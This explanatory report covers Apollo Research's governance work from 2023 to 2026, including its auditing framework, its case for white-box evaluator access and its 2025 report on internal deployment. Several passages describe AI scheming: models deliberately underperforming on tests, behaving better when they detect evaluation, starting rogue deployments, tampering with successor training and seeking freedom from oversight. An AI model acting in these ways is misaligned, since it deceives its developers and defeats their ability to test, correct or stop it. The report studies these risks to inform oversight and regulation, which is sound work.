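# Apollo Research's governance and policy work, 2023 to 2025

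## Apollo Research and the questions its policy work addresses

Apollo Research is a London organisation that tests advanced AI systems for deception. Its researchers look for systems that appear to do what their developers want while covertly working towards something else. Apollo has worked with the British government's AI Security Institute and with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable ("frontier") models. Since 2023 a small governance team at Apollo has also written proposals on how companies and governments should use such tests.

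Apollo Research went public on 29 May 2023 with two lines of technical work: interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network) and tests of how models behave (Apollo Research, 2023). From the start, it also wanted to serve as an outside auditor of frontier models and help officials draft the rules for such audits. The founders' longer post, *Announcing Apollo Research* (2023), has seven authors: Marius Hobbhahn (who became chief executive), Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun, Mikita Balesni, Jérémy Scheurer and a researcher who signed as "beren".

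### Legal form, money and clients

Apollo began as a project of Rethink Priorities, a research charity that acted as its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor takes in donations for a new project and extends its own tax-exempt status to it. In *Announcing Apollo Research*, the founders were still deciding between a non-profit and a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company that also commits itself to a stated public purpose. They were uneasy about the commercial route and wrote that trying to maximise profit from audits "introduces obvious perverse incentives". Ideally, they wanted philanthropists or public bodies to pay for everything.

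In late 2024, Apollo Research AI Foundation gained non-profit status in the United States, and Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) announced that the organisation would leave its sponsor in the following quarter. The plan seems to have been delayed, because Apollo Research (2026) did not announce the spin-off until 20 January 2026, and by then the plan was to move to a public benefit corporation. Apollo reasoned that demand for its research and tests was growing faster than a non-profit could serve. The new company bought intellectual property from the non-profit at a price set by an outside valuer. Apollo promised to spend the non-profit's remaining funds on its mission, but otherwise left the non-profit's future open.

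To protect that mission, the company reserves the third seat on its board, and the sixth once the board is that large, for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Apollo Research (2024) had already listed as one of its three official advisers.

Most of Apollo's publicly disclosed early funding came from philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, granted it $1,535,480 (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, 2023) and later $2,178,700 (*Apollo Research — General Support*). By May 2024, Apollo had seven philanthropic funding sources and two commercial contracts. The 2026 company also raised a seed round from private investors, led by the firm 50Y with nine other backers, to build a product arm. Its first product monitors AI coding agents, which write and run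 software with little supervision. Donors still cover part of the governance team's costs.

Apollo also charges the organisations whose systems it tests. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends this as fair pay at market rates and sets limits. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the result. Beyond its fees, it takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it removes staff who have a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation. These rules address the crudest conflicts, but the published version, which predates the new company by two months, does not cover sales of the monitoring product to a developer whose models Apollo also tests. Apollo's policy papers also recommend more outside testing, which Apollo sells, and no such policy could remove this milder conflict.

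Apollo's list of clients grew quickly. In its first year it tested OpenAI's fine-tuning service for weaknesses before release (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model for a particular use). It also won a contract to build tests for deception for the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, and became a member of the consortium around the equivalent American institute. In late 2024 it tested OpenAI's o1 model ahead of public release and was starting work with Amazon and Microsoft. According to Foresight Institute's short biography *Marius Hobbhahn*, Apollo's results appear in OpenAI's safety reports for o1, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and in Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* makes the broader claim of evaluations "for all major labs" in 2025, but does not name them.

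### Evaluation, audit, scheming and loss of control

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or what it tends to do. In late 2024, Apollo was planning to test whether current models had the ability to train a backdoor (a hidden flaw that someone can trigger later) into another AI system. Testing whether a model tends to plant backdoors without being asked requires a different evaluation.

Apollo uses "audit" to mean any check that gives assurance about an AI system or the company behind it. This includes both evaluations and inspections of how a company works. For example, checking whether a developer's monitoring software covers every copy of a model that staff are using counts as an audit, even if the auditor never interacts with the model.

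Scheming is the behaviour that most concerns Apollo Research. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines scheming as an AI system secretly and strategically pursuing aims that its developers never meant it to have. For example, a model might work out that its developers will restrict it if it scores too well on a test, and so give wrong answers on purpose. Honest mistakes would produce the same score, but this is scheming because the model is hiding its ability to further an aim.

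In 2024 Apollo found that several frontier models were capable of scheming in controlled settings. It concluded that developers could no longer argue that a model is safe because such models are generally unable to scheme, and it recommended that they monitor the written reasoning of their most capable models for signs of scheming. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), which describes joint work with Apollo, reported "behaviors consistent with scheming" across frontier models, again in controlled tests. These results reveal little about how often models scheme in ordinary use.

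Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can begin inside the company that built the system. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a model that starts a "rogue deployment" there, meaning that it gets itself running outside the company's oversight. Another example is a model that tampers with the training of its successor. Scheming can lead to loss of control because staff are unlikely to correct a problem that the system is hiding from them.

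### Why a testing organisation took up policy

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model could help criminals break into computer networks, so testers give it a practice network to attack. The model fails, and the testers conclude that it is safe to release. They have assumed, without stating it, that the model tried. If it recognised the test and had some reason to look harmless, they can't judge its ability from its low score.

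The same problem affects tests for any other danger. In *Our Current Policy Positions*, Apollo Research's governance team describes deception as "a horizontal layer underpinning other risks and capabilities", and uses cyberattack skills as its example. Many safety rules, whether written by companies or legislatures, require a precaution when a test shows that a system has a certain ability. A system that can hide the ability can keep the precaution from applying, which is why Apollo can claim a say in AI regulation generally even though it specializes in studying deception.

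Suspicion of deceit undermines only the reassuring results, though, because a model that breaks into the practice network has shown that it can. But companies rely on the reassuring results when they release models.

The argument's strength depends on whether real systems can deceive, can tell a test from real use, and have something to gain by holding back. In a May 2026 post about evaluators' access to models, Apollo Research calls the second condition "evaluation awareness" and warns that a system with both this and a capacity for deception could look benign in testing and act differently afterwards. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reports that models "appear more aligned when reasoning about oversight". This is good evidence that awareness of being watched changes what testers see. It does not show that a model is deliberately concealing a dangerous skill, since a model might behave better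 under observation without any further aim. The argument therefore gives more reason to distrust clean test results than to believe that any given one is false.

In 2023 most of this was still a forecast. The founders expected that sufficiently capable models would fool every test of behaviour alone, so they concluded that evaluators would need some "white-box" access, meaning access to a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Developers guard those internals as trade secrets, and an outside evaluator can see them only if the company agrees or the law requires it. This kind of testing therefore depends on contracts and regulation as well as science. In its launch post, Apollo promised to work with both companies and regulators on ways to give secure access without exposing intellectual property.

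Access alone would not have solved the problem. The founders thought interpretability was not yet ready for use on the best models, and by December 2024 Apollo's early results with white-box methods for catching deception were mixed. The methods looked useful as an additional layer of defence but too unreliable to use alone. These limits help explain why Apollo, which sells evaluations, opened its 2024 policy positions by stating that evaluations alone are insufficient.

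Another, simpler motive was that Apollo's founders thought neither experts nor the public had an accurate picture of what current models could do, and that demonstrations would help lawmakers more than abstract warnings. For the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, they built a demonstration in which a language model under pressure strategically deceives its users, and officials saw it there.

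### The governance team and its publications

*Apollo Research is hiring evals and interpretability* records that the policy team in 2023 consisted of Clíodhna Ní Ghuidhir full-time and one part-time post. Ní Ghuidhir and Lee Sharkey, who led Apollo's interpretability research, were the main contributors to the 2023 framework for auditing. Charlotte Stix, head of AI governance by late 2024 and now chief governance officer, leads the later work. She also led the chapter on loss of control in the International AI Safety Report 2026. Matteo Pistillo works on legal questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* describes his job as turning technical findings into "legally-informed AI policy advice" for companies and governments. Alejandro Ortega is also on the team.

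The work of the governance team and the testers overlaps. Hobbhahn, Balesni and Sharkey co-wrote the 2025 report on internal deployment with six others. Internal deployment means that a company makes an AI system available only within the company.

The main publications and submissions, several of them dated in Apollo Research's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts*, run as follows:

- October 2023: Apollo publishes recommendations for the UK AI Safety Summit on the 4th and, on the 11th, two recommendations to the Frontier AI Taskforce, a British government body.
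- November 2023: *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* sets out what auditors should examine over the life of an AI system.
- 2024: Apollo condenses its submissions and advice to governments into five policy positions.
- 17 April 2025: Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, turn to the risks of internal deployment.
- December 2025: a memorandum, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the European Union's main AI law reaches such systems.

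Apollo was already interested in internal deployment before it turned to the subject in 2025. In its first-year review, in May 2024, it promised to study the risks, and in its policy positions that year it called for evaluations before a company starts using a system internally. Since then, Apollo has increasingly addressed an American audience. It planned to open a Washington office in June 2026, and in September *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) described Hobbhahn's testimony to a Senate subcommittee about AI systems that deceive their developers.

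This work addresses three questions. The first is what should be checked, and when. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only in its final form, shortly before public release. A check at that point comes too late if the system can do harm during training, or while only its developer's staff are using it. Apollo's answer has been to check systems throughout their life, and to check a company's safeguards as well as its models.

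Another question is who should do the checking. A company's own staff know the system best but have the most to lose from bad findings. Outside evaluators are more independent, but they depend on the company for access and often for fees. Government institutes can do without the company's fees but still need access.

The remaining question is whether the duty should be voluntary or legal, and a current case shows why it matters. On 16 November 2026, Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly the limits on their work. By early December, Apollo was calling the access too narrow for a credible assessment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had treated the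 assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the pilot because nobody was forcing OpenAI to run it, but criticised it for falling short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged in September. Under a voluntary arrangement, Apollo can publish its complaint or leave, but it cannot compel OpenAI to give it more access.

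## The 2023 framework for auditing AI systems

In 2023 governments had written few rules for advanced AI, so an auditor had little to check a company against. Apollo's researchers started instead from the harm they wanted to prevent. On 8 November 2023 Apollo Research published *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues. The paper begins with an AI system's effects on the world, works back through their causes and considers what an auditor could check at each step. It covers only extreme risks, leaving out bias and specialised systems such as autonomous weapons.

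### The causal chain and the five audits

An AI system affects the world through its behaviour, which depends on its available affordances (resources and opportunities for affecting the world, such as internet access), its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do). Its capabilities and propensities come from its internal structure, the algorithms that its neural network runs. Learning creates that structure, and what a system learns depends on its training data and on "effective compute", the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency with which training uses it.

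All this depends on decisions by developers, who design the training, choose who gets access to the finished system and when, and protect it from theft. The company's governance and the law shape those decisions.

Suppose a chatbot tells a user how to make a dangerous pathogen. Managers had approved the training plan, the model had learned the biology because nobody removed it from the training data, the developer had given the public access to the model, and no filter blocked the request. An auditor could have stepped in at any of these points, most of which came long before the request.

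In Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), posted five days after the framework, the organisation matched the steps to five kinds of audit:

| Audit | What it covers | Example of a check |
|---|---|---|
| AI system evaluation | Behaviour, capabilities, propensities, internal structure, learning | Try to draw out a dangerous ability in a controlled setting |
| Training design audit | Training plans, effective compute, training data | Assess a training run's risks before it starts |
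| Deployment audit | Affordances that the developer grants on purpose | Decide whether customers can safely fine-tune the system |
| Security audit | Affordances that the system gains through theft, leaks or escape | Try to break in and steal the model |
| Governance audit | The institutions that build, regulate and audit AI | Map who is responsible for which decision |

All five concern AI systems rather than models alone. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model that has no hacking skills until someone puts the manual for a hacking tool into its prompt. Because the model can learn from the manual, a new prompt may call for a new audit even without retraining.

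### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of capabilities an AI system can have. Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any imaginable affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do with further affordances it could obtain from its present position. The contextual set therefore lies inside the reachable set, which lies inside the absolute set.

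The framework's example is a model, such as GPT-4, that cannot add two six-digit numbers, so six-digit addition is not one of its contextual capabilities. If the model can browse the web, it can find an online calculator and get the right answer, which makes addition a reachable capability. If the same model has no browser and no way to get one, addition is no longer reachable. It is still an absolute capability, because the model could do the sum if someone gave it a calculator.

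A more worrying case is a system whose only contact with the world is a terminal through which researchers talk to it. It can do very little from there, but if it could persuade the researchers to connect it to the internet, its reachable capabilities may already be dangerous. Restricting affordances therefore protects people less as absolute capabilities grow. Reachable capabilities are also hard for auditors to estimate, because they depend on how resourceful the system is, and tests are poor at setting an upper limit on that.

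Propensities are harder to test than capabilities. GPT-3.5 usually refused to write harmful content, but users who bypassed its safeguards showed that it could. One success in any setting proves a capability, while establishing a propensity requires a representative sample of the settings in which people might use the system. There are far too many of these settings for an evaluator to list.

### Why every change in affordances needs an audit

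Sharkey and colleagues use these definitions to support the framework's central recommendation, that developers should submit any proposed change in a system's affordances to an audit before making it. Training can raise a system's absolute capabilities while the system has almost no contact with the world. New affordances leave absolute capabilities unchanged but expand what the system can do now or soon. A test result therefore applies only to a system with the affordances it had during the test. If the developer tests a model offline and then connects it to the internet, the old result no longer covers it.

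Public release is one such change, because it suddenly multiplies the number of people who interact with the system. Earlier frameworks split an AI system's life into training and deployment. Sharkey and colleagues thought this split mattered only because it roughly tracks affordances, and that it can mislead. In online training, for example, a system learns from live interactions, perhaps with people, so it can affect the world before release. After release, the developer may add a tool for running code or remove a filter. A single check at release misses both the earlier effects and the later changes.

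The framework also proposed releasing AI systems in stages, starting with trusted researchers, with a deployment audit before each stage. Developers would publish a model's weights (the numbers that define it) only after showing that the risk was small enough, because nobody can recall copies once they have spread. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has suggested a similar rule, under which evaluators test a model again after significant changes such as linking it to web search or letting customers fine-tune it.

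Deciding which changes should require an audit is difficult. Companies edit prompts and add tools all the time, and auditing every edit would be unreasonable. Sharkey and colleagues want audits in proportion to the expected gain in capability, but they set no threshold. They also show that a change can have a large effect with little compute, citing a fine-tuning method that drastically improved performance with between 0.1% and 1% of the original training compute.

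*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) treats the same fact as an obstacle to regulation. A drug's molecule stays the same after the FDA approves it. An AI system can change when another company fine-tunes it or builds it into larger software, and that company may not know enough about the original model to test the result properly. Apollo's rule is right about where risk comes from, but a regulator would probably need a fixed list of changes that trigger an audit, and UK AISI's suggestion is closer to such a list.

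### The strongest demands

Beyond testing, Sharkey and colleagues wanted developers to register high-risk training experiments and get a regulator's approval before starting. These requirements would apply to experiments with highly capable systems, large amounts of effective compute or extensive affordances. The developer, the auditors and the regulator would each assess the risks, and a publicly accountable institution would make the final decision.

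Developers would also have to assess slightly smaller systems before they could train a larger one. Auditors cannot tell from the amount of computing power in a training run when a particular dangerous ability will appear, so increasing the size of systems in small steps gives them a chance to notice it early.

A more contentious demand was for controls on publishing some research. A better training method lets everyone do more with the same computing power, including people who want to build something dangerous. Sharkey and colleagues suggested compulsory risk assessments before publication and cited nuclear technology as a precedent. They doubted that companies would restrain themselves, because publishing brings prestige and attracts good researchers.

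Finally, Apollo argued that a worrying test result should trigger an enforceable plan, such as pausing training or blocking release. Developers could write some of these plans into the training software so that a run stops automatically. Without such consequences, the group saw little point in testing for danger, because drawing a dangerous ability out of a system creates its own risks. Apollo wanted evaluators who do this with extremely capable systems to be officially certified, and it thought some results should go to regulators but not necessarily to the developer.

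Sharkey and colleagues put safety ahead of cost, political viability and the technical barriers of the time, but wrote that all their proposals "could and should be implemented in practice". They did not explain why they thought the proposals were feasible, and Carpenter and Ezell give reasons to doubt that they are. Drug regulators can usually see which firms are testing which products, and they know many of the likely harms, such as liver damage, and how to measure them. AI regulators have much less of this information. Even drug regulation has gaps. Of 85 follow-up studies promised for drugs that American regulators approved in 2008, companies had completed 26 five years later.

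Carpenter and Ezell do not think approval is impossible for AI. Large training runs use so much computing power that the firms supplying it could help regulators detect them. Better tests could also make up for some of what regulators don't know, so much depends on how good the tests can become.

### How much weight evaluations can bear

An AI system that fails a test of some ability might have passed with a different prompt or a better tool. Sharkey and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that tests of behaviour can therefore show that an ability is present but not that it is absent, and they warned auditors not to overstate their assurances. This limitation applies even to systems that don't try to deceive anyone.

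Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) illustrates how large the uncertainty was. Subtle changes in prompt format had moved some open models' scores by as much as 76 percentage points. In late 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra set a record on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, using a new prompting technique. Within days, Microsoft narrowly beat that record using another technique. An estimate of a model's maximum ability made a week earlier would have been too low, even though the model had not changed.

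The argument does not depend on the scores of those models, which are now old. Apollo compared AI testing with the early years of aviation, before engineers could back safety standards with statistics. It suggested that a mature science of evaluation could measure how much of the range of possible inputs a test had covered, and might also support claims such as "the bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10,000 under normal use".

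*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024), whose co-authors include three Apollo researchers (Hobbhahn, Sharkey and Scheurer), compares what auditors can learn at different levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's weights and internal activity and fine-tune the model. The paper also argues for "outside-the-box" access to the training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

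Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a black-box auditor may see only refusals. An auditor with the extra access needed to fine-tune the model can undo almost all of that training with a few harmful examples and find the abilities that the refusals hid.

White-box methods might also provide some evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor checking whether a chatbot flatters users by agreeing with their politics. Without white-box access, the auditor can only look for flattery in the chatbot's conversations. White-box access lets the auditor check whether the model's internal activity carries any information about the user's politics. If it doesn't, the model can hardly be adjusting its answers to match those politics. Casper and colleagues admit that the methods for such checks are still imperfect.

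Companies worry that auditors with this much access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run their analyses on the company's own servers without copying the weights, or work in a secure room on site. Confidentiality contracts would add legal protection. Evaluators also have secrets to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that a developer who sees the test questions can spoil the test.

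Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing research group AVERI, supports Apollo's case for deeper access with experiments on OpenAI's o3 model. When researchers edited the model's written reasoning to remove passages about whether it was being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. The rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. These experiments require control over the model's reasoning, which outsiders with ordinary access do not have.

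Reading a model's reasoning is not enough either, because the model can recognise a test without writing that down. The same post cites Anthropic's analysis of its Mythos Preview model, which found spoken awareness of testing at a rate of 0.8% and unspoken awareness, visible only in the model's internal activity, at 6.5%. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have the model's unedited reasoning, its internal activity, permission to fine-tune it, and versions with weaker safeguards. It also wants outsiders to get access equivalent to that of a company's own testers, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

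These experiments make a good case that black-box results can look too reassuring, but they do not show that white-box access would make the results reliable. In July 2026, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* argued that testing the finished model would not be enough. It describes a model that schemes skilfully and whose reasoning people cannot follow. Evaluators could not detect scheming in the finished version, but they might have caught it halfway through training, before the model learned to hide it. Apollo proposes that outsiders test these intermediate versions, inspect training data and review how developers responded to warning signs. It thinks scheming would likely be much easier to see during training, but calls itself "very uncertain" about this. The proposal gives the 2023 framework's training design audits a more specific purpose.

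Alarming results can be hard to act on too. Apollo advised against deploying an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It later compared that version with the released one and found that scheming had fallen by half in tests that did not push the model towards a goal, but had not changed significantly in tests that pushed it hard. Apollo remained unsure whether its advice had been right or too cautious, partly because the tests did not separate what the model could do from what it tended to do. An enforceable action plan of the kind Sharkey and colleagues wanted would have had to specify in advance whether such results should prevent deployment, and Apollo was unsure about that even after the comparison.

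### Who should audit

Sharkey and colleagues took no firm position on who should carry out the audits, but they wanted both company staff and outsiders to have the power to audit at every stage. Apollo argues for outside auditors in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*. A company's own auditors may go easy on colleagues or avoid findings that would slow a project down. An outside firm has less reason to do either. Because it works with several developers, it can also compare their safety practices and warn regulators about a careless one. Independent checks are also less likely to all miss the same fault.

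The same post describes how auditors' incentives can go wrong. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an auditor that loses one client may lose much of its income and has a reason to please them all. Apollo Research compared this with financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. It expected that if developers chose their own auditors, competition would lower prices and, as a result, the quality of audits. It proposed that regulators choose the auditors instead. It also conceded that an auditing firm may lobby for more regulation rather than good regulation, but thought this would do no harm for now because AI had so little regulation.

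In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues argue for government auditors. They looked at nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where the risks were severe and uncertain, the information was sensitive and a few large firms dominated the market. Advanced AI may fit that description. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical evaluations, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms under public supervision could handle black-box tests and audits of governance and security.

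This would be expensive. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public staff, many of them technical specialists who are hard to hire. They also acknowledge that their evidence describes who audits in other industries but does not measure which arrangement works best.

The recommendation would take some of the most important work away from private firms that companies hire directly. Apollo could still do this work, because Stein and colleagues also accept outside experts whom a public body appoints, which is close to the remedy Apollo proposed in 2023. The more serious disagreement is therefore over who appoints and pays the auditor, and whether the government has enough expertise to judge the work.

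In 2023 Apollo thought that auditors and AI companies might develop safety standards together. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) proposes an independent board to set audit standards, like those that set accounting standards. The board would keep revising its methods, because any fixed standard would soon be out of date, and it would give a say to people whom AI might harm. It would also stop firms that sell audits from defining what a good audit is.

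Apollo is one of the firms that profit from testing, which is a reason to want its arguments confirmed by people who do not. Its financial interest does not make those arguments wrong, and some of its findings, such as its doubts about its own tests of Opus 4, do not help it sell its services.

In its 2024 policy positions, Apollo Research called for a code of conduct for evaluators, shared norms for their methods, ways to "evaluate the evaluators" and eventually certification. Certification could keep out incompetent firms, and a code could forbid the worst conflicts of interest, but a developer could still choose the certified firm it expects to be most lenient. Only Apollo's earlier proposal to let regulators choose the firm addresses this problem.

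Apollo has continued to work for the developers that hire it. It describes charging fees to the parties it works for as a temporary arrangement until the field matures enough for other mechanisms. In July 2026, it proposed outside assessments of training runs and said it intended to carry them out itself. It did not expect regulation to make these assessments compulsory in time, so its plan depends on developers agreeing to let evaluators in.

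## The 2025 report on AI used inside the companies that build it

A company can use a new AI system for months before anyone outside sees it. Apollo's 2023 framework treated this period as one of many stages in a system's life cycle. Stix and colleagues devoted *AI Behind Closed Doors* to it because they expected developers to be the first, and perhaps the only, users of their most capable future systems.

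*AI Behind Closed Doors* defines internal deployment broadly enough to cover even a small in-house program that sorts a company's email, so it limits its argument to the most advanced systems with broad abilities.

### Why a company might keep its best system

AI companies earn money by selling access to their models, but Stix and colleagues thought companies might soon have better uses for their best ones. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable staff these companies have, and a system that could do their job might take a company from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Selling access to a company's strongest system also helps its rivals catch up, which is a reason to hold back if the first company to build AI that is generally smarter than people can take most of the market.

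But companies also need income to pay for computing power, and Stix and colleagues did not estimate when faster research would be worth more than the lost sales.

Apollo Research had little evidence that companies were already holding systems back, and acknowledged this. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. According to the report, OpenAI also finished Voice Engine, which generates speech, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

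These are examples of delay, which can have a cautious motive. Stix and colleagues commended OpenAI for using the early version of Voice Engine for safety research. Their one example of a system that stayed inside the company that built it was TestGen-LLM, a specialised Meta tool that writes software tests.

### Weaker safeguards and wider permissions

Researchers inside AI companies also work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with harmful requests that public models refuse. Stix and colleagues expected pressure to weaken safeguards on internal systems, because safeguards often make a system less capable and a company risks less when customers will not see the output. They also thought staff might discover a system's dangerous abilities by using it, because nobody had tested it thoroughly first.

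An internal system may also have more resources and permissions. To do AI research, it needs computing power for experiments, access to the company's code and perhaps permission to change that code. Without limits, it might be able to alter its own training, its successor's training or the software that monitors it. Its users could be the whole staff, one team, a few executives or other AI systems. Stix and colleagues called much of this speculative because companies had published almost nothing about the permissions they gave their internal systems.

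### Two feared outcomes

The first danger the report describes is loss of control. In its example, a developer gives a system the broad task of improving AI research. The system cuts training costs to a third, so staff give it more resources and independence. Ethics reviews and legal checks then slow it down. If it gets better results by working around them, its training rewards it for doing so. Over time, the system may start to seek resources and freedom from oversight for their own sake, and hide this from the staff. Because it helps build the next system, it could pass on its faults.

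This argument depends on the "instrumental convergence" hypothesis, which holds that very different goals give a system reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down. By 2025, researchers had seen only clumsy scheming in controlled tests. It was an open question whether training on long research projects would produce stable drives of this kind, and Stix and colleagues presented it as one. Apollo returned to the subject in June 2026 with *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development*, which traces pathways from automated AI research to loss of control.

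The other danger is that a small group gains great power unnoticed, which could happen even if the AI system is perfectly obedient. Outsiders can notice a company buying chips or building data centres, but better software leaves no such trace. An executive and a few trusted researchers might have sole use of a system far ahead of any other. Stix and colleagues feared that such a group could dominate industries or, at the extreme, overthrow an elected government. A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, and some may refuse, but AI systems could take their place.

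This scenario requires more to go wrong than the first. The group must have a large lead, keep it secret, and find a way to turn it into political power. One route that Stix and colleagues describe also requires that the armed forces already depend heavily on AI.

### How fast is "runaway" progress?

Both scenarios become more dangerous if AI speeds up AI research, and Stix and colleagues offer a short calculation to show by how much. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a system to a given level. If efficiency triples in a year, a developer can match last year's system with a third of the computing power. They write efficiency after t years as

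E(t) = E0 × k^t

where E0 is the efficiency at the start and k is the factor by which it grows each year. They take k = 3 as the normal pace. They then suppose that a company puts an AI system to work on its research and that this "triples the rate of progress", so they raise k to 9. To find how long a normal year's progress would now take, they solve 9^t = 3. The answer is t = 1/2, or six months.

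The six months are correct, but making a year's progress in that time means the company has doubled its speed, not tripled it. Each normal year of progress multiplies efficiency by 3, so at double speed the yearly gain is 3 × 3 = 9. At triple speed it would be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and a normal year's progress would take a third of a year, or four months.

A constant 9x a year is still steady exponential growth, not runaway growth, and once people knew the new pace they could forecast it as well as the old one. Growth becomes runaway only if k keeps rising because each new system speeds up research more than the last. Suppose research already runs at twice its normal speed, and its speed doubles again after every normal year's worth of progress. The first year's worth takes six months, the next takes three months, and the one after that takes six weeks. However many follow, the total never exceeds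 twelve months.

Stix and colleagues thought such a feedback loop was possible and cited other researchers' modelling in support, but their own calculation does not include one. It also leaves out computing power, which researchers need for experiments and which may not grow any faster. The calculation is therefore a fair illustration of a large speed-up, but an argument for runaway progress needs evidence about the feedback loop.

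### Rules for dangerous products before sale

To show that governments can regulate a product before anyone sells it, Stix and colleagues turned to American law on pathogens, chemicals and pesticides.

| Activity | What the law requires beforehand |
|---|---|
| Possessing certain dangerous pathogens and toxins | Registration with the health department, plans for security, biosafety and accidents, and a security check by the Attorney General |
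| Research on small quantities of a new chemical | The manufacturer assesses the health risks and warns everyone exposed, including its staff |
| Trial sales of a new chemical | The manufacturer persuades the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the trial poses no unreasonable risk, and states the maximum quantity and number of people exposed |
| Testing a new pesticide | A permit from the EPA, based partly on earlier tests of toxicity |

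The pathogen rules are the best precedent for Apollo's purpose because they apply as soon as a laboratory possesses the material, whatever it plans to do with it. Stix and colleagues reviewed seven industries but concentrated on cases where regulators already controlled how products were used before they were sold, so their examples establish that such rules can work in practice, but not how common they are.

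The analogy is also weak in that the hazards of an AI system are harder to establish. Officials can list the pathogens that worry them, and a laboratory can measure how toxic a pesticide is. Sharkey and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that tests of an AI system can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot rule one out. A regulator issuing permits for internal AI would often have to rely on inconclusive results.

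Another difficulty is that the lighter rules for chemical research apply because the amounts are small. A company can run as many copies of an AI system as its computers allow, so a regulator would need some other limit, perhaps on computing power or the number of users. The lighter rules are also the closest match to everyday work inside an AI company, and they let the manufacturer judge the risk for itself.

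### The five recommendations

Most of these precedents require a government's permission, yet Stix and colleagues address their recommendations to companies. They attribute this to the limited scope of their work and take no position on where governments should eventually step in. Their plan relies on tripwires, so a company need not take burdensome measures until a test result triggers them. They hope governments will reward cooperative companies with help on security and access to energy. They also survey laws and bills that might already cover internal use.

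The report describes its measures as layers of "Swiss cheese". Each layer has holes, but the next may stop a threat that gets through.

**Detecting and controlling scheming.** Stix and colleagues proposed that companies extend their frontier safety policies to internal use, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies already mentioned in places. Before staff began using a system, the company would test whether it schemes and whether it can escape the company's controls. If a result crossed a tripwire, the company might tighten security, limit how much critical code the system could write on its own, or decide not to use it. Outside experts would take part, with access to the system's written reasoning and permission to fine-tune it. Stix and colleagues also wanted researchers to develop "coup evaluations", which would test whether a system would help someone seize power.

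Internal usage policies would set out which staff and which other AI systems may use a new system, and for what purpose. For example, a security research team might get full access while the sales department gets none. Permissions would narrow as systems became more capable.

The 2025 report proposes two new oversight bodies to enforce the rules. The Internal Deployment Team, made up of technical and governance staff, would run the tests, put the restrictions in place and write a report. The Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would read that report and decide whether the company may use the system. If the Board approved, it would write the usage policy. Afterwards it could review how staff were using the system, audit their permissions and ask for outside assessments.

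**Targeted transparency.** Before internal use began, the Board would give the system's users and selected government agencies a "system card" describing what the system can do and how the company has made it safe. Both would also see the usage policy, and agencies could receive the test results where national security was at stake. The public would get only an outline of the safety arrangements, because Stix and colleagues feared that more detail would intensify the race between companies. Independent researchers would therefore have little information for checking what companies told officials.

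Under disaster resilience plans, companies and governments would agree in advance who does what in an emergency. Each company would write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the setting where staff will use it. Any incident that undermined the argument would activate the plan. Staff could report hidden failures through an anonymous channel run by an independent third party.

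### Can the company overrule its board?

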